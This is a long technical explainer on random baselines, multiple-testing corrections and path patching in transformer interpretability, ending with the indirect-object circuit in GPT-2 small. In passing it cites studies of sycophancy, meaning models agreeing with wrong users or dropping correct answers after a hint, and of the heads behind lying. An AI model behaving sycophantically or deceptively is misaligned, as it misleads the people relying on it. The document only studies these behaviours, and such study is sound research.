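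Researchers can randomise weights by redrawing all of them, redrawing a single layer, or rotating a head's matrix so that it keeps its strength but changes direction, as Wang does for composition scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, recommends reporting which variant was used, since different variants test different things. Studies that remove labelled heads often randomise the choice of heads instead, which leaves the trained model intact.

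Re-pairing is the natural way to check whether head 4.11 aligns with the keys of head 5.5 in particular or with those of most later heads. A researcher can compare 4.11's match with 5.5 to its matches with the other 83 heads it can send to. If 4.11 aligns with most of them, the value for 5.5 will fall in the middle of the others. With 83 alternatives, the p-value cannot go below 1/84, or about 0.012. Some of the alternatives are also induction heads, which should match well.

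Shuffling role labels should take layers into account. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads that matter most for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) with those that matter most for lying. In a model with 208 heads, the two lists of 15 heads had 13 in common, where random lists would share about one. However, important heads may cluster in certain layers for any task, which would produce some overlap by itself. For example, two random lists of 12 heads from a 144-head model share one head on average, but they share six on average if both are drawn from the same two layers of 12 heads each. The study therefore also shuffled labels within each layer. In eight models, none of the 10,000 shuffles matched the observed overlap.

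### A role claim that beats one baseline and fails another

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for heads that carry out simple calculations in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, he selected five heads whose removal harmed performance on questions about adding and subtracting clock times more than on other tasks. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (natural-log units) on the clock-time questions and by at most 0.486 nats on any other task. He also compared sets of heads selected this way with random sets. The selected sets were unusual in the cases he checked, which is evidence against the null hypothesis that any heads would matter as much.

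A label such as "selects time addition" implies more than that a head is important. Quirke tested this label on the leading head of the five by copying the head's state from a prompt about addition into a matching prompt about subtraction. If the state contained the choice of operation, the model should shift towards the answer that addition would give. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 nats when Quirke copied the state from a prompt that asked for the same computation in a different form. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers rose too, so the head seems to carry broad information about the prompt rather than the operation in particular.

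Comparison with random sets could not reveal this, because it only tests whether these heads matter more than others. The same-computation control keeps the head and the intervention fixed and removes only the change of operation. Quirke gives no uncertainty intervals for these older experiments, so the gap between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise. Even if it is, the results don't support the label, because the first number would have to be clearly larger than the second.

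### Testing thousands of edges

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats this mistake on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. It tests many directions in each layer for correlation with the sentiment of film reviews, and still finds correlations with p-values below 0.05.

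The risk is greater for the 28,512 edges of GPT-2 small. About 1,426 of them would pass a threshold of 0.05 even if none had a real effect. A researcher who calculates p-values as $b/R$ with 1,000 draws per edge would also get about 28 that are exactly zero by chance. Phipson and Smyth give the same warning for 30,000 genes, and no later correction can remove the false zeros.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which its inventors published in 1995, instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher accepts. For $m$ tests and a tolerated share $q$, it works as follows:

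1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank $i$ with the limit $iq/m$.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Accept that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

Here are six invented p-values, with $q = 0.05$:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | Yes | Yes |
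| 2 | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.0250 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0333 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0417 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.640 | 0.0500 | No | No |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure accepts the first four results, including the one with a p-value of 0.020, which exceeds its own limit. Five results would pass without correction, and only one would pass with the Bonferroni correction.

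At a cut-off of 0.030, chance alone would let through at most 6 × 0.030 = 0.18 false results on average, which is 4.5% of the four accepted results and below the tolerated 5%. At a cut-off of 0.045, the figure would be 0.27 out of five, or 5.4%, which is too high. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, or depend on one another only in certain ways. Edges that share a sender or a receiver are not independent, so a researcher has to check that they depend on one another in one of the permitted ways. The result also depends on which tests the researcher treats as one family, since query, key and value edges can be corrected together or separately. Quirke applied the procedure within each family of tests in his later experiments.

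The number of draws matters much more once the p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons. With 250 draws per edge, about 114 of the 28,512 edges would reach the minimum p-value of 0.004 by chance. No edge could pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% unless at least 2,272 edges reached that minimum. A Bonferroni correction at the same level would require at least 570,239 draws per edge.

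One way around this is to compare the largest real value with the largest value in each random draw. Each draw then includes the same search across edges as the real data, so 250 draws are enough for a p-value of 0.004 for the top edge. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this kind of baseline for learned features. It used the raw difference because random labels gave larger values than the real labels when each difference was divided by its own spread. For edges, the drawback is that one noisy head can dominate the maxima and hide real but moderate effects elsewhere.

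### Far from chance but small

An edge can have a low p-value and still have little effect on the model's output. Suppose that a model's logit difference (the score of the right next token minus that of a chosen wrong one) is 3.0, and that patching one edge lowers it by 0.015. If patching a random edge typically changes it by 0.0015, the real edge's effect is ten times the typical random effect but only 0.5% of the logit difference.

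In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) trained a small transformer with a change that removes the part of each head's output that points along the value vector of the head's current position. Over eight paired training runs, this lowered the model's prediction error by 0.0029 nats (p = 0.0023). The effect is hard to attribute to chance, but it raises the typical probability of the right token by only about 0.3% in relative terms. In a control that used an arbitrary fixed direction instead, the error rose by 0.0011 nats (p = 0.197).

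Effects of very different sizes can also all have very small p-values. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) compared scores computed from the weights of Llama-3.1 8B with the heads' outputs when the model ran. The correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.36 for mapping a word to its last letter, but both p-values were below $10^{-127}$ because each comparison covered so many heads. A reader therefore needs the size of the effect and the spread of the random values as well as the p-value.

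### Random matrices in place of heads

Elhelo and Geva's method estimates what a head writes without running the model. The head's output-value matrix, combined with the vectors for input and output tokens, gives a score for every pair of tokens. For a relation such as country to capital, they count how often the right answer, such as "Paris" for "France", is among the highest-scoring tokens. In most of their tests on GPT-2 XL, a larger, 1,200-head relative of GPT-2 small, the answer had to be in the top ten. They call a head a relation head if it passes this test for at least 15% of the relation's pairs. One of the relations is copying a token, which is what the output of an induction head should do.

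A threshold of 15% seems low, and a matrix might pass it merely because related words have similar vectors. If a random matrix turns "France" into something close to "Paris", it may also turn other countries into something close to their capitals. To check this, Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads in each layer with random matrices that had the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices counted as relation heads, compared with 250 heads in the trained model. In the five other models, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, no random matrix did.

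The comparison also accounts for the number of relations. A head counts if it passes for any one of them, so it has several chances to pass by luck, but the random matrices had the same chances. Taken at face value, the five random successes suggest that about 2% of the 250 labels could be due to chance.

Two features of the test weaken it as evidence. Elhelo and Geva chose the 15% threshold partly by comparing trained heads with random ones, so the clean separation between them is not independent confirmation. The random matrices also match the overall size of the real heads' weights but not their structure. A head in GPT-2 XL passes everything through 64 dimensions, whereas a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix of independent random numbers has no such bottleneck. Random matrices with the same bottleneck might pass more or less often.

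### Networks with random weights

Other researchers randomise a whole network and apply their method to it unchanged. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into learned features. In automated interpretability, a language model describes each feature in words, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

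Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with several altered versions:

- In two versions they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the vectors for tokens.
- Another version was the model as it had been before any training.
- In a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the input contained no consistent words.

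The scores were similar for trained and random models in many settings, especially in the larger models, but were close to chance in the control. A high score can therefore come from the words in the text, which a random network passes on in a recognisable form, so it doesn't show that training produced the feature.

Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with another measurement, the number of different tokens that activated each feature. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The score's failure to separate the models weakens it as evidence of learned computation, but doesn't discredit every feature or label based on an autoencoder.

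Classifiers trained on a model's activations raise the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used such classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. The classifiers beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none differed significantly from classifiers trained on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the classifiers on the middle layers differed significantly from those trained on the random versions. The other layers may still contain that information, because much of it is already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

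### Vectors that point the same way anyway

Some measurements compare the directions of two vectors, and in a trained model many vectors point in similar directions regardless of their role. Basavaraj and Kumar measured how closely a head's output aligns with the value vector at its current position, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. As a baseline, they replaced the value vector with one from a random earlier position in the same text.

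In GPT-2 small, the average cosine was 0.483 and the baseline was 0.299. The remaining 0.184 is specific to the current position. Across nine models with 5,408 heads in total, the baseline accounted for 48% to 63% of the cosine. Subtracting the baseline may overcorrect, because a head's output is an average over value vectors from earlier positions, so part of its alignment with an earlier vector comes from actual attention to that position.

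The size of the baseline also depends on text length. As texts grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the real cosine in GPT-2 small changed by 0.016 but the baseline changed by 0.096. The share specific to the current position was 23.5% for the shortest texts and 41.2% for the longest. Researchers therefore have to compute the baseline on the same texts as the real value, cut to the same length.

On average, GPT-2 small put 40.3% of its attention on the first token and 0.3% on each of the next three. This comparison rules out a general tendency to attend to early positions as the explanation for the attention sink.

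Basavaraj and Kumar also tested whether their measurements were repeatable. They removed the aligned part of one head's output at a time and measured the change in prediction error on each half of their texts. The correlation between the two halves across heads was 0.80 in GPT-2 small but only 0.42 in a Pythia model of similar size. If a measurement changes this much between sets of texts, a failure to beat the baseline may just reflect noise.

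### What an untrained network cannot control for

An untrained network has none of the general behaviours that training produces, and its attention is usually spread almost evenly. On 40-token passages, an even spread would give the first position about 0.034 of the attention, far below the 0.563 measured in the middle layers of GPT-2 small. Nearly every trained head would score above an untrained baseline for sink behaviour.

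Tests based on the model's output have a similar weakness. An untrained network cannot complete the sentence about Mary and John, so its logit difference is close to zero and there is little performance for patching an edge to disrupt. Almost any edge that matters in the trained model will look exceptional by comparison. Heap and colleagues found the same problem with a standard score for autoencoders, which measures how much of a model's performance survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. They concluded that the score makes sense only for the trained model, because random models predict very badly with or without the replacement.

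Training also changes the size of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that a model with random weights matching the trained mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than the model from before training did. They suspect the difference in size explains this. Researchers who use the starting weights as a baseline can therefore mistake an effect of size for evidence of a learned mechanism. A partly trained version of the model is a closer comparison because it already has some of the general structure.

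Comparing the edge from head 4.11 to head 5.5 with the same edge in an untrained GPT-2 small could show at most that training aligned the output of 4.11 with the keys of 5.5, not that this alignment is unusual among trained heads.

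## Evidence from path patching: how the effect of one edge is isolated

Researchers find out which earlier head makes head 5.5 attend where it does by intervening on the model while it runs. In activation patching, they run the model on one text, store one component's output, and insert it into a run on a slightly different text. The change in the prediction shows how much of the difference between the two texts passes through that component.

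When a researcher patches head 4.11 in this way, every later component receives the altered output. If the model then favours "Mary" less strongly over "John", the change may have come through the key edge into 5.5, any of the other 251 outgoing edges, or the direct route from 4.11 to the logits. The experiment measures only their combined effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two arrangements that look the same under this test. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also reads from A and strengthens or cancels the signal. Path patching can distinguish them because it lets the altered output reach only one chosen target.

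Ordinary activation patching can also miss heads. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on the Mary and John task. They tried three metrics and two ways of altering the second "John", and every combination detected only one of the two induction heads. They concluded that finding the whole circuit also takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

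### The four runs

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022. For the key edge from 4.11 to 5.5, the reference input is the sentence about Mary and John. Their counterfactual input keeps the sentence but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Every name is a single token, so the positions in the two texts line up. The procedure takes four runs:

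1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the reference input and store the same outputs.
3. Run the reference input again with the sender's output set to its counterfactual value and all other heads held at their reference outputs. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation. Record the key that the receiver computes from this altered stream.
4. Run the reference input once more, and replace only the receiver's key with the recorded one. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.

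The effect of the edge is the logit difference in run 2 minus the logit difference in run 4. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of texts. In pseudocode:

```
cf  = run(counterfactual)
ref = run(reference)

mid = run(reference,
          set  sender output   = cf[sender],
          hold all other heads = ref,
          recompute MLPs and layer normalisation)
new_key = key the receiver computes in mid, at the chosen position

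out = run(reference,
          set receiver key = new_key,
          recompute everything after it)

effect = logit_difference(ref) - logit_difference(out)
```

Run 3 blocks indirect routes. If the sender is head 2.2, its altered output could change 4.11, which could then change 5.5. Holding 4.11 at its reference output removes that route. Run 4 returns the sender to its reference value, so its other edges carry their usual values and the only change enters through the receiver's key. The outputs of heads after the receiver can still change.

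A researcher can also patch several receivers in run 4. Wang and colleagues patched the keys of their induction heads together when they searched for senders, so the effect they measured for 4.11 is its combined effect through those heads. Isolating the edge from 4.11 to 5.5 requires repeating the procedure with 5.5 as the only receiver.

### An example with numbers

This example uses invented figures and the earlier six-token sequence (start marker, A, B, C, D, A), with a counterfactual that replaces the first A with E. The receiver is an induction head at position 6, and the sender is a previous-token head that marks position 3, which holds B, as "preceded by A". In the reference run, the receiver's attention scores are 4 for position 3, 2 for the start marker and 0 for the other four positions. The sender supplies 3 of the 4 points for position 3. Each unit of attention on B adds 2 to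 the logit difference.

In run 3 the sender writes "preceded by E" instead. This does not match a query for A, so the sender's 3 points disappear and the score for position 3 falls to 1. The softmax function turns the scores into these weights:

| Run | Score for position 3 | Attention on B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Key patched, MLPs recomputed | 1 | 0.19 | 1.73 |
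| Key patched, MLPs held fixed | 2 | 0.39 | 2.13 |

With the MLPs recomputed, the edge has an effect of 1.27. The value at position 3 has not changed, so the receiver would still copy B if it attended there. If ordinary activation patching of the same sender lowered the logit difference by 1.80, the remaining 0.53 would come from the sender's other edges and from interactions between edges.

### What counts as part of the edge

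The last row of the table assumes that 1 of the sender's 3 points reaches the receiver through an MLP, which reads the sender's output and writes something the receiver can use. Wang and colleagues include such routes by recomputing the MLPs in run 3. Holding the MLPs at their reference outputs leaves only what the receiver reads directly from the sender, and the effect falls to 0.87. The choice may matter more for the edge from 2.2 to 6.9, which spans four MLPs, than for the edge from 4.11 to 5.5, which spans one. Holding the MLPs fixed is the closer match for a comparison with scores computed from the weights of two heads.

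A similar question is whether to freeze the layer normalisation scale. A counterfactual output can change the length of the stream vector at a position, and the model then rescales everything the receiver reads there, including what other heads wrote. Freezing the scale at its reference value prevents this but gives the receiver an input that the model would not have produced.

The researcher also has to choose which positions to patch. Wang and colleagues patched the keys only at the word after the first "John" ("went" in the example sentence) because, according to the induction account, the relevant information is there. If they had patched the keys at every position, the measured effect would also include any effect 4.11 has on 5.5's attention to other words.

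In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys, so replacing a key affects more than one receiver. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a vision-language model in which four heads share each set of keys. Its patch changes one head's attention scores for the chosen tokens and leaves the shared keys unchanged.

### The choice of counterfactual

Path patching can only detect information that differs between the two texts. Suppose a researcher replaces just the second "John" with "Mary". Heads attend only to the current position and earlier ones, so the output of 4.11 at "went" is identical in both texts. Patching it changes nothing, so the measured effect of its key edge into 5.5 at that word is exactly zero, however much the model depends on that edge.

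| Counterfactual | What the sender's new output lacks | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Another text of the same kind | Whatever varies between such texts | Facts common to all of them remain |
| The same text with one fact changed | That fact | Anything else the sender passes on goes unnoticed |
| An average over many texts | Whatever varies between them | The average may match no real output |
| Zero | Everything | Later components may rely on the usual average |
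| A text with noise added to its token vectors | Hard to specify | The model may behave in ways it never does on real text |

Wang and colleagues took replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names because every sentence in their task repeats a name. An output from another task sentence, or an average over such sentences, would still carry the information that some name occurs twice. They didn't replace outputs with zero because that gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output.

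Replacing a component's output with zero can also lead to the opposite conclusion from replacing it with its value on another text. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above 0 and "no" otherwise. On one text the score is −1, and two components contribute −0.5 each. On another text they contribute +1 each. Giving either component its value from the other text raises the score to 0.5, which flips the answer to "yes". Setting either one to zero raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays "no". *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that there are cases where patching any one component flips the answer but removing any one does not.

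Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, compared patching from a real alternative text with patching from noise. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with a somewhat larger number. They replaced one head's output at a time along all its paths, using either its output for a different N or its output when random noise corrupted the number's token vector. They then measured the probability that the model continued with any number, which was 88.1% without an intervention.

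| Head altered | Different number | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| 6.1 | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| All heads | 88.1% | 26.9% |

Heads 5.6 and 6.1 matter under noise but not when another number replaces N. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that both heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, information that noise destroys but another number preserves. If so, the two experiments measure different things, and these heads don't belong among those that use the size of N.

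The noise may also have made the heads behave abnormally, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concede that without a known right answer, nobody can tell which result is closer to the true mechanism. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this disruption on the Mary and John task. On intact sentences, the heads that copy the right name gave it 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. When Zhang and Nanda replaced that "John" with "Mary" instead, the heads kept their usual attention pattern with the two names swapped. Noise also made head 0.10, which normally helps with the task, appear to harm it.

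### The direction of patching

Wang and colleagues start from the reference text and insert counterfactual values, a method called noising. Denoising starts from the counterfactual text and restores reference values. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric. If the output needs both of two components, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either component is enough, denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one has no effect because the other still works.

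Both situations can arise for an induction head. The head needs a key marked "preceded by John" and a query for "John". In the text with three unrelated names, the query is for "Carol", so restoring the key edge alone produces no match, and denoising would miss the edge. In a counterfactual that changes only the first "John", the query is still for "John", so denoising can detect the edge. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 send similar information to the same keys. If either were enough by itself, noising one would have no effect. Wang and colleagues found that noising each one had an effect, so neither can fully replace the other.

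Using both directions guards against these blind spots. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores each set of heads by both how much of an effect disappears when the set's outputs are replaced and how much returns when they are restored.

### The choice of metric

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. The logits are nearly a linear function of the residual stream, so a component's contribution to the logit difference depends little on what the others contribute. Probability lacks this property, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the token's initial probability.

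Measuring effects by probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda detected one such head, 11.10, with the logit difference but not with probability. In their altered text, the originally correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027, and patching head 11.10 caused a drop of only 0.022.

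A patch that merely damages the model, so that it no longer prefers either name, also moves the logit difference towards zero. Under noising, this looks like the loss of an important edge. Checking the logits of "Mary" and "John" separately helps to expose such cases. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest using internal quantities as metrics. For an edge into a head's keys, the natural metric is that head's attention, since that is all a key can change directly. If patching the edge from 4.11 to 5.5 lowered the logit difference without changing the attention of 5.5, something would be wrong with the experiment.

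### From one edge to a set of paths

Wang and colleagues' procedure measures one connection at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it so that a researcher can test whether a list of paths accounts for a behaviour. Their method copies parts of the network's computation until every path has an input of its own. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream:

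$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Labelling the copies separately gives

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Paths on the researcher's list receive the reference input $x_r$, and all others receive the counterfactual input $x_c$. Only the input copy $x_3$ passes through both layers, so setting it to $x_c$ changes only the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$.

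With the invented functions $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(u) = u^2$, a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0, the outputs are:

| Copies set to the counterfactual | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| $x_3$ (the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$) | 4 | 8 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ (everything $f_0$ sends) | 2 | 10 |
| All four | 0 | 12 |

Ordinary activation patching of $f_0$ would give the change of 10. The edge into $f_1$ accounts for 8 of it.

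For a real network, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average over many pairs of texts. If $G_H$ is the network with the unlisted paths altered and $\delta$ measures how much two outputs differ, the average unexplained effect (AUE) and the average total effect (ATE) are

$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c))\big] \qquad \text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(x_r),\, G(x_c))\big]$$

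and the proportion explained is $1 - \text{AUE}/\text{ATE}$. In the example, a hypothesis that lists every path except the edge has a proportion explained of $1 - 8/12$, or 33%, so the edge clearly belongs on the list. A complete list scores 100%. The proportion can fall below zero, because altering some paths can disturb the output more than altering all of them.

Here the researcher alters everything believed to be irrelevant and hopes for a small change, whereas Wang and colleagues alter the edge they suspect and look for a large one. On the "[N]-" prompts, treating all heads of GPT-2 small except 8.8 and 9.1 as unimportant still gave a score of 72.8%, and exempting eight heads gave 98.0%.

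Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual text for all the unlisted paths. If three components computed the same thing and a later one averaged their outputs, using a different text for each of the three would give the later component a mixture that no single text produces. Reusing one text also saves computation, which matters because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

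A high proportion explained can be misleading. For example, a model's loss becomes very large when the model gives the correct token a very low probability. If loss is the metric, the counterfactual text makes the ATE so large that even a poor list of paths scores close to 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by a smaller number in these cases, such as the loss from giving every token the same probability.

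### Random baselines for an edge

An effect of 1.27 might still be typical for edges of its kind. A researcher can check this by varying the sender, the receiver or the counterfactual.

| Varied | For the key edge from 4.11 to 5.5 | If the effect is about as large as before |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Other heads in layer 4 | Disturbing 5.5 through almost any head in that layer does as much |
| Receiver | Other heads in later layers | The effect of 4.11 is not specific to 5.5 |
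| Counterfactual | Texts that differ elsewhere but keep "John" before "went" | The edge carries something other than the preceding token |

Layer 4 has only 11 other heads, so a comparison within the layer cannot give a p-value below 1/12, or 0.083. Ranking head 4.11 among all 60 possible senders lowers the minimum to 1/60, or 0.017, but mixes heads from different layers, whose typical effects may differ. The published controls of these kinds compare groups of heads or whole layers rather than single edges between heads.

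Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used random senders in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a study of why language models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In Gemma-2-2b, they suspected that three heads that attend to the letter in the hint act through three later heads. Giving the earlier heads the outputs they have without the hint corrected 17 of 76 wrong answers. When the researchers also held the later heads at their hint-affected outputs, the same change corrected only 1. Nearly all of the effect therefore passed through the later heads.

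Gupta and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three random heads from the same range of layers. These corrected 10 answers, but only 3 when the later heads were held fixed, so most of their effect also passed through the later heads. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the path is not specific to the heads they had suspected. One random set cannot give a p-value below 0.5, but it was enough to undermine the claim of specificity that the fall from 17 corrected answers to 1 had seemed to support.

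A control can also separate two parts of an effect. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied hybrid models, in which recurrent layers with a running memory replace most of the attention layers. In one story a ball belongs to Alice, who is in the garden, and the model has to work out where the ball is. They took the outputs of selected recurrent layers from a story in which the owner is Bob, inserted them into the story about Alice, and tested which owner's location a later attention layer retrieved. As a control, they repeated this with nearby recurrent layers that seemed to contribute almost nothing. In one model, Nemotron-H, the control layers made the model look up Bob's location almost as strongly as the selected layers did, but only the selected layers greatly weakened the lookup for Alice. Measuring only the lookup for Bob would have hidden this difference.

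Kale and colleagues also varied the counterfactual. When they took the outputs from a story with the same owner but a different answer, the model still looked up the original location. The effect therefore depended on the owner's identity and did not come from disturbing the layers. In a similar check, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of their duplicate-token and induction heads with those from sentences that repeat a different name at the same positions. The logit difference changed by less than 8% of the drop from patching the heads that read these outputs, which supports their view that the outputs point to a position.

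*How VLMs Plan What's Next* comes closest to using random receivers as a control. It repeats each patch on a random set of heads from the same layers as the selected ones, but does not isolate any single sender's effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls, random heads and a counterfactual that follows the same rule with different tokens, and attributes an effect to the circuit only if it exceeds both.

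Random heads may need to match the tested heads in more than their layer. A random sender that puts nearly all its attention on the start token may write very little, so almost any active head would have a larger effect. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares sets of heads with random sets from the same layers, and with random sets that also give a similar amount of attention to images. For senders like 4.11, the equivalent would be to match random heads on output size or the strength of previous-token attention. Closer matching does not always make the test harder, since one set of heads in that work had a larger effect than all 20 sets matched on attention, but at least one of the 20 sets matched only by layer had an effect at least as large.

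### Limits of the method

The proportion explained measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, so a set can score close to 100% and still omit paths that the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components whose majority vote decides the output. Any set that contains a majority of them explains the output fully, even if it omits the rest, which also vote.

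Redundancy also lowers the measured effect of a single edge. In run 4, the later heads can respond to the change, and some become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, an edge that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would have a measured effect of 0.3.

Effects can cancel within a single text or across texts. Within a text, two paths can cancel, for instance when a component erases information that another path carries. Each path then looks important if tested separately, but altering both together changes almost nothing. Across texts, an edge that raises the logit difference by 1 in half the texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half has an average effect of zero. Taking the absolute change in each text before averaging avoids cancellation across texts,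 but Wang and colleagues averaged first, both when measuring edges and when judging their whole circuit.

These results hold only for the kind of text tested. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, so a key edge from 4.11 to 5.5 that is strong in those sentences may not be strong in computer code or repeated random tokens. Paths that cancel on one kind of text may not cancel on another. Even within the tested kind, a sample of a few hundred pairs can miss rare texts on which the model works differently.

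The size of an effect does not show which information produced it. If patching the edge from head 4.11 to head 5.5 with 4.11's output on a text with other names lowers the logit difference, the lost information may be that "John" came before "went", but it may equally be something else that changed with the names. Only further counterfactuals that each change one fact can separate these possibilities.

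## What path patching has found about duplicate-token and induction edges

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence and found the key edges that the two-head account of induction predicts. A year later, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested that account on ordinary text in a much smaller model, where it explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads contribute.

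### Tracing a circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the other name by 3.56 on average. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences and gave it an average probability of 49%.

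A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, rule out any name that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure. They found these heads by working backwards from the output. At each step they patched the paths from every possible sender into one input of the heads they had already found, then examined where the newly found heads attend.

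| Input patched | Position | Heads found | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final residual stream | "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (name movers); 10.7, 11.10 (negative name movers) | The names |
| Queries of the name movers | "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 (S-inhibition heads) | The second "John" |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | The second "John" | 0.1, 3.0 (duplicate-token heads) | The first "John" |
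| The same values | The second "John" | 5.5, 6.9 (induction heads) | The word after the first "John" |
| Keys of the induction heads | The word after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 (previous-token heads) | The token before |

On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues used each head's output-value matrix to simulate full attention to a name. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

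For the next step back, Wang and colleagues patched only the name movers' queries. They reasoned that the values just copy tokens, and that "Mary" comes too early for its keys to hold much information about the task. This is plausible, but the search would have missed any sender that acts through those keys or values. The four heads they found are called S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject, "John". When all four were patched together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

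### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. In some the names were different, and in others the first two names had changed places. The resulting logit differences were:

| Name in the signal | Original position | Reversed position |
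|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The sum $2.31p + 0.99t$ fits these values with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. Here $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or other name. Position therefore matters more than the name. The position signal also seems to be relative, since the logit difference barely changed (from 3.56 to 3.57) when the outputs came from sentences with a longer opening.

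The S-inhibition heads place 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" and do not attend to the first. Information about the first "John" must therefore reach the second through earlier heads, so Wang and colleagues examined the values at the second "John". Four heads had a significant effect. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", and heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it.

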